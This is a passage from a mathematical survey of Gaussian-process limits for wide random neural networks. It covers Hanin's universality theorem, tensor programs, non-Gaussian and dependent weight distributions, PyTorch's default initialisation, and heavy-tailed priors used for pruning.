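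Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Hanin with the first proof of this property, called universality, for deep networks. In 2021, Jung, Lee and colleagues also obtained a Gaussian limit for symmetric weights with finite variance, but only for bounded activation functions, a restriction that excludes ReLU.

### Hanin's theorem

| Part of the network | Assumption |
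|---|---|
| Depth, input and output dimension | Fixed |
| Hidden widths | All tend to infinity, at any relative rates |
| Weights | √(C_W/n) times independent draws from one distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and all higher moments finite |
| Biases | Independent of each other and of the weights; normal with mean 0 and variance C_b, which may be 0 |
| Activation function | Absolutely continuous, with a polynomially bounded derivative |

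An absolutely continuous function is the integral of its derivative, which may fail to exist at a few points, such as the kink of ReLU. The derivative must satisfy |σ'(z)| ≤ c(1 + |z|^k) for some constants c and k. ReLU, tanh and z³ meet both conditions. The step function is not absolutely continuous, because its derivative is zero wherever it exists and integrating it does not reproduce the jump. The function e^z fails the bound because its derivative grows faster than any power of z.

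Under these assumptions, the network converges to a Gaussian process with mean zero and independent outputs, as a random continuous function on any bounded region of inputs. From the second layer on, the kernel follows the usual recursion, which depends on the weight distribution only through C_W. A tanh network with normal first-layer weights therefore has the same limit whether its later weights are normal, uniform, or √(C_W/n) with a random sign.

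The theorem assumes that all moments are finite because, as in the proof by Matthews and colleagues, bounding the moments of a layer with a steep activation function requires higher moments of the layer below. With σ(z) = z³ and three hidden layers, the variance of the output depends on the 54th moment of the first-layer pre-activations. Much weaker moment conditions are enough for flatter activation functions. Giovagnini and colleagues assume only finite third moments for the weights after the first layer, but they require σ and its first three derivatives to be bounded. If the weights have infinite variance, the limit can be stable instead of Gaussian.

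### The proof in four steps

Hanin first fixes the values of the last hidden layer. Each output is then a bias plus a sum of n independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal at any finite list of inputs. With those values fixed, different outputs are independent because each has its own weights and bias.

The covariance Σ(x, x') in this conditional central limit theorem is C_b plus C_W times the average of h_j(x) h_j(x') over the frozen units, so it is random. Hanin calls such an average a collective observable when the same function is applied to each unit's pre-activations.

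The hardest step is proving a law of large numbers for collective observables. These are averages of dependent terms, so the main task is to show that the covariance c between two terms, f(z_i) and f(z_j), tends to zero. Two units in a layer are independent given the layer below, so c comes entirely from the randomness of that lower layer. It equals the variance of m(Σ'), where Σ' is the conditional covariance for this layer and m(Σ') is the mean of f(z) given Σ'. If the law holds for the layer below, Σ' converges to a constant, because it is a collective observable of that layer. Then c tends to zero and the law holds for this layer too. The induction starts at the first layer, where the units are independent and c is zero.

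In the ReLU network with C_W = 2, no biases and first-layer variance 1, the conditional variance of the second layer has variance 5/n. For the third layer, the formula v/n + (1 − 1/n)c, with v the variance of a single term, gives

(5 + 30/n)/n + (1 − 1/n)(5/n) = 10/n + 25/n²

At width 100 this variance is 0.1025. Dependence between units contributes 0.0495, nearly half, but this contribution shrinks as fast as the rest as the width grows.

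Finally, Hanin replaces the random covariance Σ with its limit K. For normal weights, this step uses the characteristic function, as in the proof by Bracale and colleagues. The outputs also become independent, because they depended on each other only through the random Σ.

### Swapping the weights one at a time

For other weights Hanin uses an exchange argument due to Lindeberg. It compares the network with a second one that has the same first layer and normal weights afterwards. Consider a single output, let w be one of its weights, h the number that w multiplies, and S the rest of the sum. For a smooth function g,

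g(S + wh) = g(S) + g'(S) wh + ½ g''(S) w²h² + remainder

The remainder is at most a constant times |wh|³. Because w is independent of S and h, the averages of the other terms depend on w only through its mean and variance. Replacing w with a normal weight that has the same mean and variance therefore changes the average of g by order n^(−3/2). After all n replacements, the total change is of order n^(−1/2).

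For example, suppose every h is 1 and each weight is 1/√n times an exponential variable shifted to mean zero. The sum has a third moment of 2/√n, which is 0.2 at n = 100. A sum of normal weights has a third moment of zero, so replacing the 100 weights one at a time with normal ones lowers the third moment by 0.002 each time. At n = 10,000, replacing all the weights lowers it by only 0.02.

Weights deeper in the network are harder to replace because they affect every unit of the next wide layer. Giovagnini and colleagues point out that the simplest estimate contains the cube of that layer's width. If the next layer has 100 units, the layer below needs far more than 10^12 units before the estimate becomes small. Hanin avoids this problem by observing that the mean and variance of a collective observable involve at most two units of its layer. The proof can treat those two units as if they were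 the outputs, and then move down a layer.

To prove that the network converges as a whole function, Hanin bounds its steepness. A bounded region of inputs produces vectors with n coordinates in a hidden layer, but these vectors form a set of at most n_0 dimensions. The number of small balls needed to cover this set therefore does not grow with n. This gives each layer a constant that bounds its steepness on the set with probability at least 1 − ε/(L + 1). The product of the L + 1 constants bounds the steepness of the network with probability at least 1 − ε.

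### Tensor programs

Yang had proved a Gaussian limit for many more architectures two years before Hanin, in *Tensor Programs I* (2019), but only for normal weights. A tensor program is a list of instructions that multiply vectors by random matrices, add vectors, or apply a function to each coordinate. Fully connected networks are simple examples. Yang also covers transformers and recurrent networks, which apply the same weight matrix at each step of a sequence.

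The layer-by-layer argument fails when layers share weights. Suppose the same matrix W produces both z_1 and the next vector z_2 = Wσ(z_1). Conditioning on z_1 gives information about W, so the entries of W are no longer independent draws. Yang's solution relies on W having normally distributed entries, because they remain jointly normal when W is conditioned on linear equations, though with a different mean and covariance.

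The central theorem concerns averages over units, like Hanin's law of large numbers, but it covers all the vectors in a program at once. Let g¹, …, g^M be the vectors of pre-activations, each with n coordinates. For a large class of functions ψ,

(1/n) [ψ(g¹_1, …, g^M_1) + … + ψ(g¹_n, …, g^M_n)] → E[ψ(Z)]

where Z is a normal vector with M coordinates, whose means and covariances one computes line by line from the program. Two vectors that come from different weight matrices are uncorrelated in the limit. If they come from the same matrix, as Wh and Wh', their covariance is C_W times the average product of h and h'.

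Yang tested the theory on a recurrent network with 1,000 error-function units. The network processed a seven-word sentence and a nine-word sentence, producing one number after each word. The theory predicts that these 16 numbers are jointly normal. Across 100,000 random networks, the joint distribution of the two final numbers closely matched the prediction. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) has since added error bounds.

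The activation function in Yang's theorem needs no smoothness at all. It must only satisfy

|σ(z)| ≤ exp(C|z|^(2−ε) + c)

for some positive constants C, c and ε. This allows the step function and e^z, which Hanin's theorem excludes, but not exp(z²).

### The extension to non-Gaussian matrices

*Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* (Golikov and Yang, 2022) drops the assumption that the weight matrices are Gaussian. Their entries must be independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n (the constant C_W can go into the activation function), but need not be identically distributed. Their k-th moments must be at most a constant times n^(−k/2). This moment condition excludes, for example, the weights in the one-layer counterexample that are zero with probability 1 − 1/n, because their fourth moment is of order 1/n and the condition allows at most a multiple of 1/n².

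A matrix with non-normal entries has no convenient distribution once some of its products with vectors are known, so Yang's earlier proof fails. Golikov and Yang instead turn a normal matrix Ã gradually into the non-normal matrix A:

A(t) = Ã cos(πt/2) + A sin(πt/2), for t from 0 to 1

Since cos² + sin² = 1, the entries keep the same variance throughout, whereas a straight line from à to A would halve it at the midpoint. Golikov and Yang show that the averages in the program change at a rate of order n^(−1/2) along this path, so they have the same limit at both ends. This argument changes all the weights gradually, while Lindeberg's replaces them one at a time.

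The main theorem requires an activation function with derivatives of every order, all polynomially bounded, which excludes ReLU. A second version in the appendix requires only that the function be Lipschitz, so it covers the Gaussian limit for ReLU. This version does not extend to the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network, because gradients involve the derivative of ReLU, which is discontinuous at zero.

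| Theorem | Weights between hidden layers | Activation function | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews and colleagues | Normal | Continuous, linear envelope | Countably many inputs |
| Yang | Normal | Growth slower than exp(z²); jumps allowed | Finite lists of inputs |
| Hanin | One distribution with all moments finite | Absolutely continuous, polynomially bounded derivative | Whole functions |
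| Golikov and Yang | Independent, possibly with different distributions; bounded moments | Infinitely smooth, or Lipschitz | Finite lists of inputs |

None of the four theorems covers a deep network of step units with random-sign weights. The limit should still hold, because the jump at zero matters only when a pre-activation is exactly zero. If an even number n of units each output 1 or −1, their weighted sum is exactly zero with probability about 0.8/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

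### Which parameters keep the shape of their distribution

Golikov and Yang also give a rule for telling where the shape of the distribution matters. They count how many dimensions of a parameter array grow with the width. The weights between two hidden layers form an n × n matrix, so both dimensions grow, and only the mean and variance of these weights affect the limit. For first-layer weights, hidden biases and output weights, one dimension grows. For the output bias, none does. Two random initialisations lead to the same limiting behaviour, before and during training, if these other parameters have exactly the same distribution in both. (The paper's abstract has the answer the wrong way round.)

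Before training, the rule is stricter than necessary for the output weights. They multiply n terms that are then summed, so only their variance matters. But during training, a step of gradient descent shifts the pre-activation of unit j in the last hidden layer in proportion to its output weight v_j. Under maximal update parametrisation, this shift does not vanish with width, so the activation function's input depends on v_j and the whole shape of v_j's distribution matters.

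| Parameter | Where the shape of its distribution survives before training |
|---|---|
| Weights between hidden layers | Nowhere |
| Output weights | Nowhere |
| First-layer weights | In the kernel |
| Hidden biases | In the kernel |
| Output bias | In the distribution of the output itself |

### Why the first layer is an exception

In a deep network, as in one with a single hidden layer, first-layer pre-activations need not become Gaussian, because each sums over a fixed number of inputs. Their distribution enters the kernel of the next layer,

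K_2(x, x') = C_b + C_W E[σ(z(x)) σ(z(x'))]

where z is a first-layer pre-activation with its actual, possibly non-normal distribution. The pre-activations of the second layer are Gaussian in the limit, so the usual recursion applies from there.

Golikov and Yang show how much the first-layer weights can matter, using an activation function that is 1 between −1/2 and 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Consider a network with one hidden layer, no biases and the one-dimensional input 1. If the first-layer weights are 1 or −1, every hidden unit outputs 0, so the network's output is 0 at any width. If they are standard normal, 38% of the hidden units output 1, and the network's output tends to a normal variable of variance 0.38 C_W.

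ReLU networks show a subtler effect. Take two input coordinates, one hidden layer and no biases. All symmetric weight distributions with the same variance then give the same output variance at any single input, because ReLU halves the mean square of every symmetric variable. But the correlation between the outputs at two orthogonal inputs varies:

| First-layer weights | Inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | The same inputs rotated by 45° |
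|---|---|---|
| Random sign | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Normal | 0.318 | 0.318 |

At the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), a unit's pre-activations are proportional to its two weights. After the rotation, they are proportional to the sum and the difference of those weights. If the weights are random signs, either the sum or the difference is always zero, so no unit is active at both inputs and the correlation is zero.

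With Gaussian weights, the kernel stays the same when all inputs rotate together. If the first-layer weights have another distribution, the kernel can also depend on how the inputs are oriented relative to the coordinate axes. Further layers reduce this effect but don't remove it. For example, a second ReLU layer turns correlations of 0.5 and 0 into 0.61 and 0.32, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.5 to 0.29.

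Golikov and Yang note that the effect also weakens when an input has many coordinates of similar size, because the first-layer sum is then nearly normal. For an image of 784 equally bright pixels and uniformly distributed weights, the pre-activation has a fourth moment of 2.998 when scaled to variance 1. At the same scale, the fourth moment is 1.8 for a single uniform weight and 3 for a normal variable.

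Gaussian convergence does not require Gaussian first-layer weights, although Giovagnini and colleagues write that these weights need to be Gaussian. Their formula for the kernel does depend on that assumption. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023), in *Beyond IID Weights*, remark that it is enough to draw each first-layer unit's whole weight vector independently from a common distribution, though the first kernel is then more complicated.

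### An output bias that is not Gaussian

The output is f(x) = b + g(x), where g is the weighted sum and approaches a Gaussian process. If b is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the output at each input tends to an even mixture of two normal distributions. This mixture has two humps, as in the earlier example, only if the standard deviation of g(x) is below 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the mixture is harder to see because it has a single hump and its fourth moment, scaled to variance 1, is 2.92, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The mixture also can't be detected from the difference f(x) − f(x'), which is normal in the limit because the bias cancels.

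By a theorem of Cramér, if the sum of two independent random variables is normal, then each of them is normal or constant. A Gaussian limit therefore requires an output bias that is normal or constant, at least in the limit, whatever the weights are.

### Hidden biases that are not Gaussian

If the output bias is normal or zero and the hidden biases are independent draws from a non-Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance C_b, the output still becomes Gaussian, because it remains a sum over many hidden units, each with a small weight. Nait Saada and colleagues state that Gaussian biases are necessary for Gaussian pre-activations, but this is true only of biases in the same layer as the pre-activations.

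The kernel does change. To derive it, let G_ℓ be the kernel of the weighted sums in layer ℓ, leaving out the bias. With normal first-layer weights,

G_1(x, x') = C_W (x · x')/n_0

A unit's pre-activation at x is g(x) + b, where g has kernel G_ℓ and b is the bias, which is the same at every input. In the next layer, therefore,

G_(ℓ+1)(x, x') = C_W E[σ(g(x) + b) σ(g(x') + b)]

The expectation is over g and b, which are independent. Adding the variance of the output bias after the last hidden layer gives the output's kernel. If b is normal, g + b is a Gaussian process with kernel G_ℓ + C_b, and the formula becomes the ordinary recursion. Otherwise, the kernel can depend on the whole distribution of b.

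With σ(z) = z² one can see exactly what survives. Write g and g' for the values at x and x'. Then

E[(g + b)² (g' + b)²] = E[g² g'²] + C_b (G(x, x) + G(x', x') + 4G(x, x')) + E[b⁴]

The last term is the fourth moment of the bias. It equals 3C_b² for normal biases and C_b² for biases of ±√C_b, so replacing one with the other changes the next kernel by 2C_W C_b² at every pair of inputs. With a linear activation function, the bias would affect the kernel only through C_b.

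The size of the change depends on the activation function. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and no output bias, and that the weighted sums at two orthogonal inputs are independent with variance 1. The outputs at these inputs then have the following correlations:

| Activation function | Hidden biases 1 or −1 | Standard normal hidden biases |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Step from −1 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

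### Three remedies

Normal biases, which Hanin chooses, keep both the Gaussian limit and the standard kernel with its term C_b.

Setting the biases to zero also works, but it restricts the functions the network can represent. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c f(x) for every positive c, so its output is zero at x = 0 and changes linearly along every ray from the origin. A tanh network without biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x).

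Hanin mentions the other option but does not adopt it, which is to let the variance of the biases shrink with width, as the variance of the weights does. For example, a bias of ±1/√n has a size of about 0.03 at n = 1,000. The biases may then have any such distribution, but they contribute nothing in the limit, so the kernel is the same as for a network with zero biases.

### PyTorch's default layer

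The default in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, comes close to this last remedy. According to its documentation, the *Linear* layer draws both weights and biases uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of incoming connections. For the weights, this is the old recipe that Glorot and Bengio criticised, with C_W = 1/3. Each bias has variance 1/(3n) and acts like the weight on an extra unit whose output is always 1. It is one of n + 1 terms of similar size, so its contribution becomes negligible as n grows, and the output is Gaussian in the limit even though no weight or bias is normally distributed.

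In the first hidden layer, by contrast, the biases keep the variance 1/(3n_0) at any width, because the number of incoming connections is the input dimension n_0. The biases and weights of this layer are uniformly distributed, and the kernel depends on the shapes of both distributions.

For ReLU, the variance q_ℓ of the pre-activations in layer ℓ can be followed exactly. All the distributions are symmetric, so ReLU halves the mean square, and

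q_(ℓ+1) = q_ℓ/6 + 1/(3n)

At infinite width the last term disappears and the variance falls sixfold per layer. A finite network departs from this after a few layers. For an input of 784 coordinates with mean square 1, the variances are:

| Pre-activations in layer | Width 1,000 | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0015 |
| 6 | 0.00044 | 0.000043 |
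| 11 | 0.00040 | 0.0000000055 |

At width n the variance settles at 2/(5n), where the small biases of each layer offset the sixfold reduction. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, the output is typically about 0.02 in size, while the infinite-width kernel implies 0.00007. The two variances would be close only if each hidden layer had far more than 70 million units.

This remaining output carries almost no information about the input. Subtracting the outputs at two inputs cancels the biases, so the mean square of the difference falls by a factor of at least six per layer. For two orthogonal inputs of the size above, the outputs typically differ by at most about 0.0001. The default therefore puts a deep ReLU network well inside the ordered phase.

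The value 1/3 comes from a setting in PyTorch's code that was not chosen for ReLU. In *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear*, the layer draws its weights with a routine for the rule of He and colleagues. When the routine's parameter a is 0, the weights are uniform between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), but the layer passes a = √5, which divides the variance by six. According to a reply in the forum thread *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation*, this was meant to reproduce a recipe that LeCun and co-authors published in 1998. Calling the routine with a = 0 restores C_W = 2. If the biases keep their default, the variance then grows by 1/(3n) per layer, or by about 0.003 over ten layers of width 1,000.

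Theorems for non-normal weights now include error bounds too, in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and in the work of Giovagnini and colleagues.

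## 2019 to 2024: dependent weights and non-zero means

The theorems of Hanin and of Golikov and Yang allow many weight distributions, but they assume that every weight has mean zero and is independent of the others. Training removes both properties, and designers who want networks to use fewer computing resources often choose weight matrices whose entries depend on each other from the start. The Gaussian limit still holds after many such changes, but it fails when weights share a random quantity that does not average out as the network widens.

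### Means must shrink like 1/n

If every weight into a unit has mean m, the means contribute m(h_1 + … + h_n) to the pre-activation. Unlike the random parts of the weights, the means do not cancel, so their contribution grows like nm unless the h_j average to zero. *Richer priors for infinitely wide multi-layer perceptrons* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2019) therefore uses weights with variance C_W/n and mean μ/n. At width 10,000 with C_W = μ = 1, the mean is 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01.

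Even such a tiny mean changes the limit. By the law of large numbers, the means together contribute μE[h(x)], a fixed function of the input. If the output weights have non-zero means, the network approaches a Gaussian process with mean function μE[h(x)] instead of zero. In a hidden layer, the shift changes the kernel of the next layer, which becomes, without biases,

C_W E[σ(u + μE[h(x)]) σ(v + μE[h(x')])]

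Here u and v are the jointly normal variables of the ordinary recursion, and h is a unit in the layer below.

A negative mean can make inputs merge more slowly in deep ReLU networks. With zero means and C_W = 2, two orthogonal inputs had a correlation of 0.494 in the third layer. If the weights into the second layer have μ = −2, that correlation is 0.288. The variance in the third layer also falls, to 0.23 of its former value, because a ReLU unit with a negative shift usually outputs zero. Later weights must be larger to compensate.

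Tsuchida and colleagues compared their kernels with random networks of 3,000 units per layer and found good agreement. They also fitted the Gaussian process to three regression problems with four to ten training points. At every depth, a non-zero mean gave the highest marginal likelihood. It lowered the test error at some depths, but deeper models with a free mean overfitted. On a sine curve, the models with μ = 0 did about as well or better at every depth.

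In a tanh network whose first-layer weights and biases are symmetric about zero, E[h(x)] is zero, so means of μ/n in later layers have no effect in the limit. Larger means of μ/√n would add the same random term, μ(h_1 + … + h_n)/√n, to every unit of the next layer. The pre-activations would not explode, but the units would remain dependent at any width.

### Exchangeable weights

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Tsuchida and colleagues therefore study weight matrices whose distribution stays the same when the rows or the columns are reordered. They cite a proof that training with common methods such as stochastic gradient descent preserves this symmetry. However, their prior assumes that different layers are independent, which does not hold after training.

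By a theorem of Aldous, one can write every infinite matrix with this symmetry as

F_ji = F(A, B_j, C_i, D_ji)

where F_ji belongs to the connection from unit i to unit j, and all the variables on the right are independent. To get the weights, Tsuchida and colleagues divide the variation due to D_ji by √n and the mean that remains, given A, B_j and C_i, by n. The variables play different roles in the limit:

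| Variable | Which weights share it | Role in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | All weights in the layer | Can make the kernel random |
| B_j | Weights into unit j | Affects the kernel only through averages |
| C_i | Weights out of unit i | Affects the kernel only through averages |
| D_ji | None | Makes the sums normal |

A layer contains many B_j and C_i, so the law of large numbers applies to them, but it contains only one A. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process conditional on A, and in general a mixture of Gaussian processes when A is random. Williams's random variance, shared by all the output weights, has the same effect. The limit is a single Gaussian process if F does not depend on A, and sometimes even if it does. For example, in F = √2 D − 1.5AC, where all the variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the AC term makes the weights dependent but averages out because C has mean 0.

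Tsuchida and colleagues widen the layers one after another, leave out biases and assume that the necessary limit theorems apply, a step they call non-rigorous. In their simulations, the distance between the network's distribution and the predicted one fell towards zero as the layers widened, but more slowly for deeper networks.

### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix whose rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix does not change the vector's length. A random orthogonal matrix, drawn uniformly and multiplied by √C_W, is a common alternative to independent weights.

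For n = 2, such a matrix is a rotation or a reflection, so one angle and one sign determine all four entries. Before scaling by √C_W, the first row is (cos θ, sin θ) and the second is (−sin θ, cos θ) or (sin θ, −cos θ). Any two entries are uncorrelated, because their product averages to zero over the angle and the sign. But the entries are dependent, because the squares in each row sum to 1. For larger n, the entries are still uncorrelated, with variance 1/n. Their dependence weakens but never disappears at finite width, so theorems that require independent weights do not apply.

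### Four conditions in place of independence

Nait Saada and colleagues prove a Gaussian limit for a class of weight matrices that they call pseudo-iid, where "iid" stands for independent and identically distributed. A matrix W belongs to this class if it meets four conditions:

1. Reordering the rows or the columns does not change its distribution.
2. The entries have mean zero and variance C_W/n and are uncorrelated.
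3. For every fixed vector a of length s, the eighth moment of a_1 W_i1 + … + a_n W_in is at most K s⁸/n⁴, with a constant K that does not depend on n.
4. The quantity (n²/C_W²) E[W_i1 W_k1 W_p2 W_q2], whose entries come from two different columns, tends to 1 if i = k and p = q, and to 0 otherwise.

The weight matrices of different layers are independent. The biases are normal, the activation function has a linear envelope, and all the hidden layers widen together. The first-layer weights are independent and normal, because the input dimension does not grow and dependence among them would not fade.

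The proof follows Matthews and colleagues, who wrote a pre-activation as (X_1 + … + X_n)/√n and applied a central limit theorem for exchangeable terms. The first condition makes the X_j exchangeable. The second keeps their variance stable and gives E[X_1 X_2] = 0.

The third condition makes the moments of a weighted sum behave as they would with independent weights. If the weights are independent and normal, for example, the sum is normal with variance C_W s²/n, and its eighth moment is 105 C_W⁴ s⁸/n⁴. The bound is used in the proof to show that eighth moments stay finite from layer to layer, which excludes rare, very large terms.

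The fourth condition gives E[X_1² X_2²] → v², so that no random scale common to the whole layer survives. Suppose the entire matrix has a random variance, either 0.5 C_W/n or 1.5 C_W/n with equal probability. Its entries are uncorrelated, but for i = k and p = q the quantity in the fourth condition is 1.25 at every width, and the limit is a mixture. For two entries of an orthogonal matrix that share neither a row nor a column, the quantity is

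n(n + 1)/((n − 1)(n + 2))

which is 1.2 at n = 3 and 1.002 at n = 30.

### Low-rank and block-sparse matrices

A matrix of rank r can be written as a product CP, where C has r columns and P has r rows. Multiplying a vector by P and then by C takes far fewer operations if r is small. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 100, it takes 200,000 multiplications instead of a million. Nait Saada and colleagues choose the columns of C as perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span a random r-dimensional space, and they fill P with independent draws. Both factors keep their distribution under reordering, so CP meets the first condition. The distribution of P must have suitable moments for CP to meet the third.

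The fourth condition requires the rank to grow with the width, and Nait Saada and colleagues let it grow in proportion. If the rank r were fixed at 1, every pre-activation in the layer would be a multiple of the same random sum, so the units could not become independent. For any fixed r, the quantity in the fourth condition tends to 1 + 2/r for two entries in the same row. A matrix of fixed rank acts like a narrow linear layer between two wide ones, which also leads to a mixture of Gaussian processes.

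A block-sparse matrix has non-zero entries only in certain rectangular blocks, a pattern that hardware can exploit. Because the pattern is fixed, reordering the rows would change the distribution. Nait Saada and colleagues remove this dependence on order by filling the blocks with independent draws and then shuffling the rows and columns at random. At width 300 with five diagonal blocks of 60 × 60, each unit receives 60 connections instead of 300. The number of connections per unit has to grow with the width, because a unit with three incoming connections sums only three terms however wide the network is, and the central limit theorem does not apply.

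The kernel recursion is the same for all these matrices if the entries have variance C_W/n. If only a fifth of the entries are non-zero, those entries must have variance 5C_W/n. With that correction, the edge of chaos lies at the same C_W and C_b as for ordinary weights.

### How quickly they converge

Nait Saada and colleagues drew 10,000 random seven-layer tanh networks for each kind of weight, at widths 3, 30 and 300, and examined the pre-activations in the fifth layer. The rank of the low-rank matrices was half the width, and the block size of the sparse ones was a fifth of the width. At width 30, the histograms for a single input already matched the predicted normal curve very well.

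For the joint distribution at two inputs, orthogonal weights converged fastest. A plausible reason is that they preserve length up to a fixed scale, so the mean square of a layer's weighted sums is exactly C_W times the mean square of the values coming in. With independent normal weights, this ratio varies from draw to draw, with a relative standard deviation of 26% at width 30. In plots for a single input, however, independent uniform weights approached the normal distribution fastest. They also did best in a test of whether two units become independent, where low-rank and block-sparse weights were somewhat slower. The comparisons are visual, so they give little information about rates of convergence.

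### One random variance per unit

In *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, every hidden unit j has its own random variance S_j, which all its outgoing weights share. The weight from unit j to unit k is

W_jk = √S_j V_jk

with independent standard normal V_jk. A unit with a large S_j has a strong influence on every unit in the next layer, and a unit with S_j = 0 has none. Many researchers had already used such priors to find units they could delete.

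The S_j are independent draws from one distribution, which may change with the width n. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* assumes that the sum S_1 + … + S_n converges in distribution. If every S_j equals C_W/n, the sum is C_W and the weights are independent and normal.

In general, the limit of the sum has two parts. Choose a small threshold u. The expected number of variances above it is

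n P(S_j > u)

If this number tends to zero for every u, no single unit matters in the limit. If it tends to a positive value for some u, a random number of units keep a variance above u however wide the layer becomes. The variances of such units form the jump part of the limit. The remaining variances are tiny but numerous, and their sum settles down to a constant a, the constant part. (More exactly, a is what the variances below u add up to when first n goes to infinity and then u goes to zero.)

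The network approaches a Gaussian process if every hidden layer has a positive constant part and no jump part. With a jump part in even one hidden layer, the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes. For one hidden layer, the kernel shows why:

K(x, x') = C_b + a E[h(x)h(x')] + s_1 h_1(x)h_1(x') + s_2 h_2(x)h_2(x') + …

Here s_1, s_2, … are the jumps, and h_1, h_2, … are the random outputs of the corresponding units. The term containing a is an average over infinitely many negligible units, so it is fixed. The terms after it come from individual units and differ from one random network to the next.

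In the proof for several inputs, the layers widen one after another, but they can widen together for a single input and activation functions like ReLU.

### Four examples

The following table compares equal variances with four ways of choosing them at random, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. The input is scaled so that the first pre-activations have variance 1. In every row but the last, the variances sum to 2 on average, at least in the limit.

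| Variance S_j | Constant part | Expected number of S_j above 0.1 in the limit | Limiting output at one input | Correlation between the squares of two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/n | 2 | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| Inverse gamma, shape 2 and scale 2/n | 2 | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| Bernoulli: 1 with probability 2/n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2 | Exactly 0 with probability 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Beta, parameters 1/n and 1/2 | 0 | 3.6 | Product of two independent standard normals | 0.25 |
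| Horseshoe: π²U²/n², with U the absolute value of a Cauchy variable | 0 | 6.3 | Cauchy | Undefined |

The inverse-gamma variances have the form Y_j/n, where the distribution of Y_j does not depend on n and has a finite mean. By the law of large numbers, the sum of the variances tends to that mean, and no jumps remain in the limit. The Y_j correspond to the variables C_i of Tsuchida and colleagues. Here the Y_j have infinite variance, so the weights violate the eighth-moment condition of Nait Saada and colleagues, but the limit is still Gaussian. The four pseudo-iid conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

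A prior designed to favour sparse networks can also lead to a Gaussian process limit. One example is the group lasso, a penalty that pushes all the outgoing weights of a unit towards zero together. This prior has no jump part under the scaling that keeps the sum of variances finite.

With Bernoulli variances, the infinitely wide layer behaves like a finite one with a random number of units, two on average. About 14% of such networks have no active units and compute the zero function. In a version of the beta example with parameters β/n and β/2, the sum of the variances has mean 2 and variance 4/(2 + β) in the limit. Raising β therefore makes the kernel less random without changing its average, and gradually brings back the Gaussian limit.

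### Large weights and dependent outputs

In the mixture limit, some weights stay large. With horseshoe variances, the largest weight into an output has a median absolute value of about 2.3 in any very wide network, compared with about 0.06 in a network with equal variances and 10,000 units.

Different outputs also remain dependent, because they depend on the same few important units. With independent heavy-tailed weights, individual weights also stay large, but the outputs are independent. In simulations with two outputs, the correlation between their squares fell from 0.020 at width 100 to 0.002 at width 2,000 for equal variances, and from 0.11 to 0.005 for inverse-gamma variances. For beta variances it stayed around 0.3. The horseshoe estimates jumped between 0.25 and 0.995, as expected because the outputs have infinite variance.

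### Deleting units

If the constant part is zero, a small share of the units accounts for almost all of a wide layer's variance. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* proves that, in this case, if any fixed proportion of the units is deleted, starting with those with the smallest S_j, their share of the total variance tends to zero as the layer widens. For ReLU-like activation functions, if the expected sum of the variances also converges to a finite value, the mean squared change in the output tends to zero.

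For example, if 2,000 units have horseshoe variances and we delete the 90% with the smallest S_j, the deleted variances add up to about 0.015, while the median of the total is about 14. With equal variances, deleting 90% of the units always removes 90% of the variance.

To test this on trained networks, the researchers used three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units and added the prior to the training objective as a penalty. They trained the S_j along with the other parameters, except in the network with equal variances, where every S_j stayed at 1/n. They then deleted units, choosing them by S_j or, with equal variances, by the size of their weights. On MNIST, the average accuracies over five runs were:

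| Units deleted per layer | Equal variances | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 71.7% | 97.9% |
| 95% | 23.9% | 97.9% |
| 98% | 12.1% | 64.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, deleting 95% of the units reduced the accuracy from 88.0% to 19.6% with equal variances, but only from 88.7% to 88.5% with the horseshoe. Another heavy-tailed distribution of variances gave results close to the horseshoe's.

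The researchers also looked for learned features by finding the images that most strongly activated each of the leading units in the first hidden layer. Several of these units responded to nearly the same images when the variances were equal, but the units responded to more varied images when the variances were heavy-tailed.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced ordinary training with approximate sampling from the Bayesian posterior. The horseshoe network again kept its accuracy on MNIST, which was 97.8% before they deleted 95% of the units and 97.6% after. They then trained a small classifier on the most active units' outputs for images from another data set. This worked well for the heavy-tailed priors, but with equal variances, more training images did not help. However, the images that most strongly activated the leading units no longer differed noticeably between the priors.

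These results fit the theory, but they do not isolate the effect of the jump part. The heavy-tailed networks had an extra trainable variance for every unit and a penalty that favours small variances, while the network with equal variances had neither. A fairer comparison would include the group lasso, which also encourages the removal of whole units but has a Gaussian limit. In the Bayesian experiment, the network with equal variances reached 90.2% accuracy on MNIST before any deletion, far below the 98.75% that Lee, Bahri and colleagues obtained with a ReLU Gaussian process. The approximate sampler or the choice of variances may therefore explain part of its poor performance.

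## 2018 to 2026: how close a finite network is to the limit

In 2018, Matthews and colleagues used simulations to estimate the error in describing a finite-width network as a Gaussian process. Mathematicians have since proved bounds on this error. For normally distributed weights, the best bounds shrink as fast as the error itself as the network gets wider.

### Measuring the error by simulation

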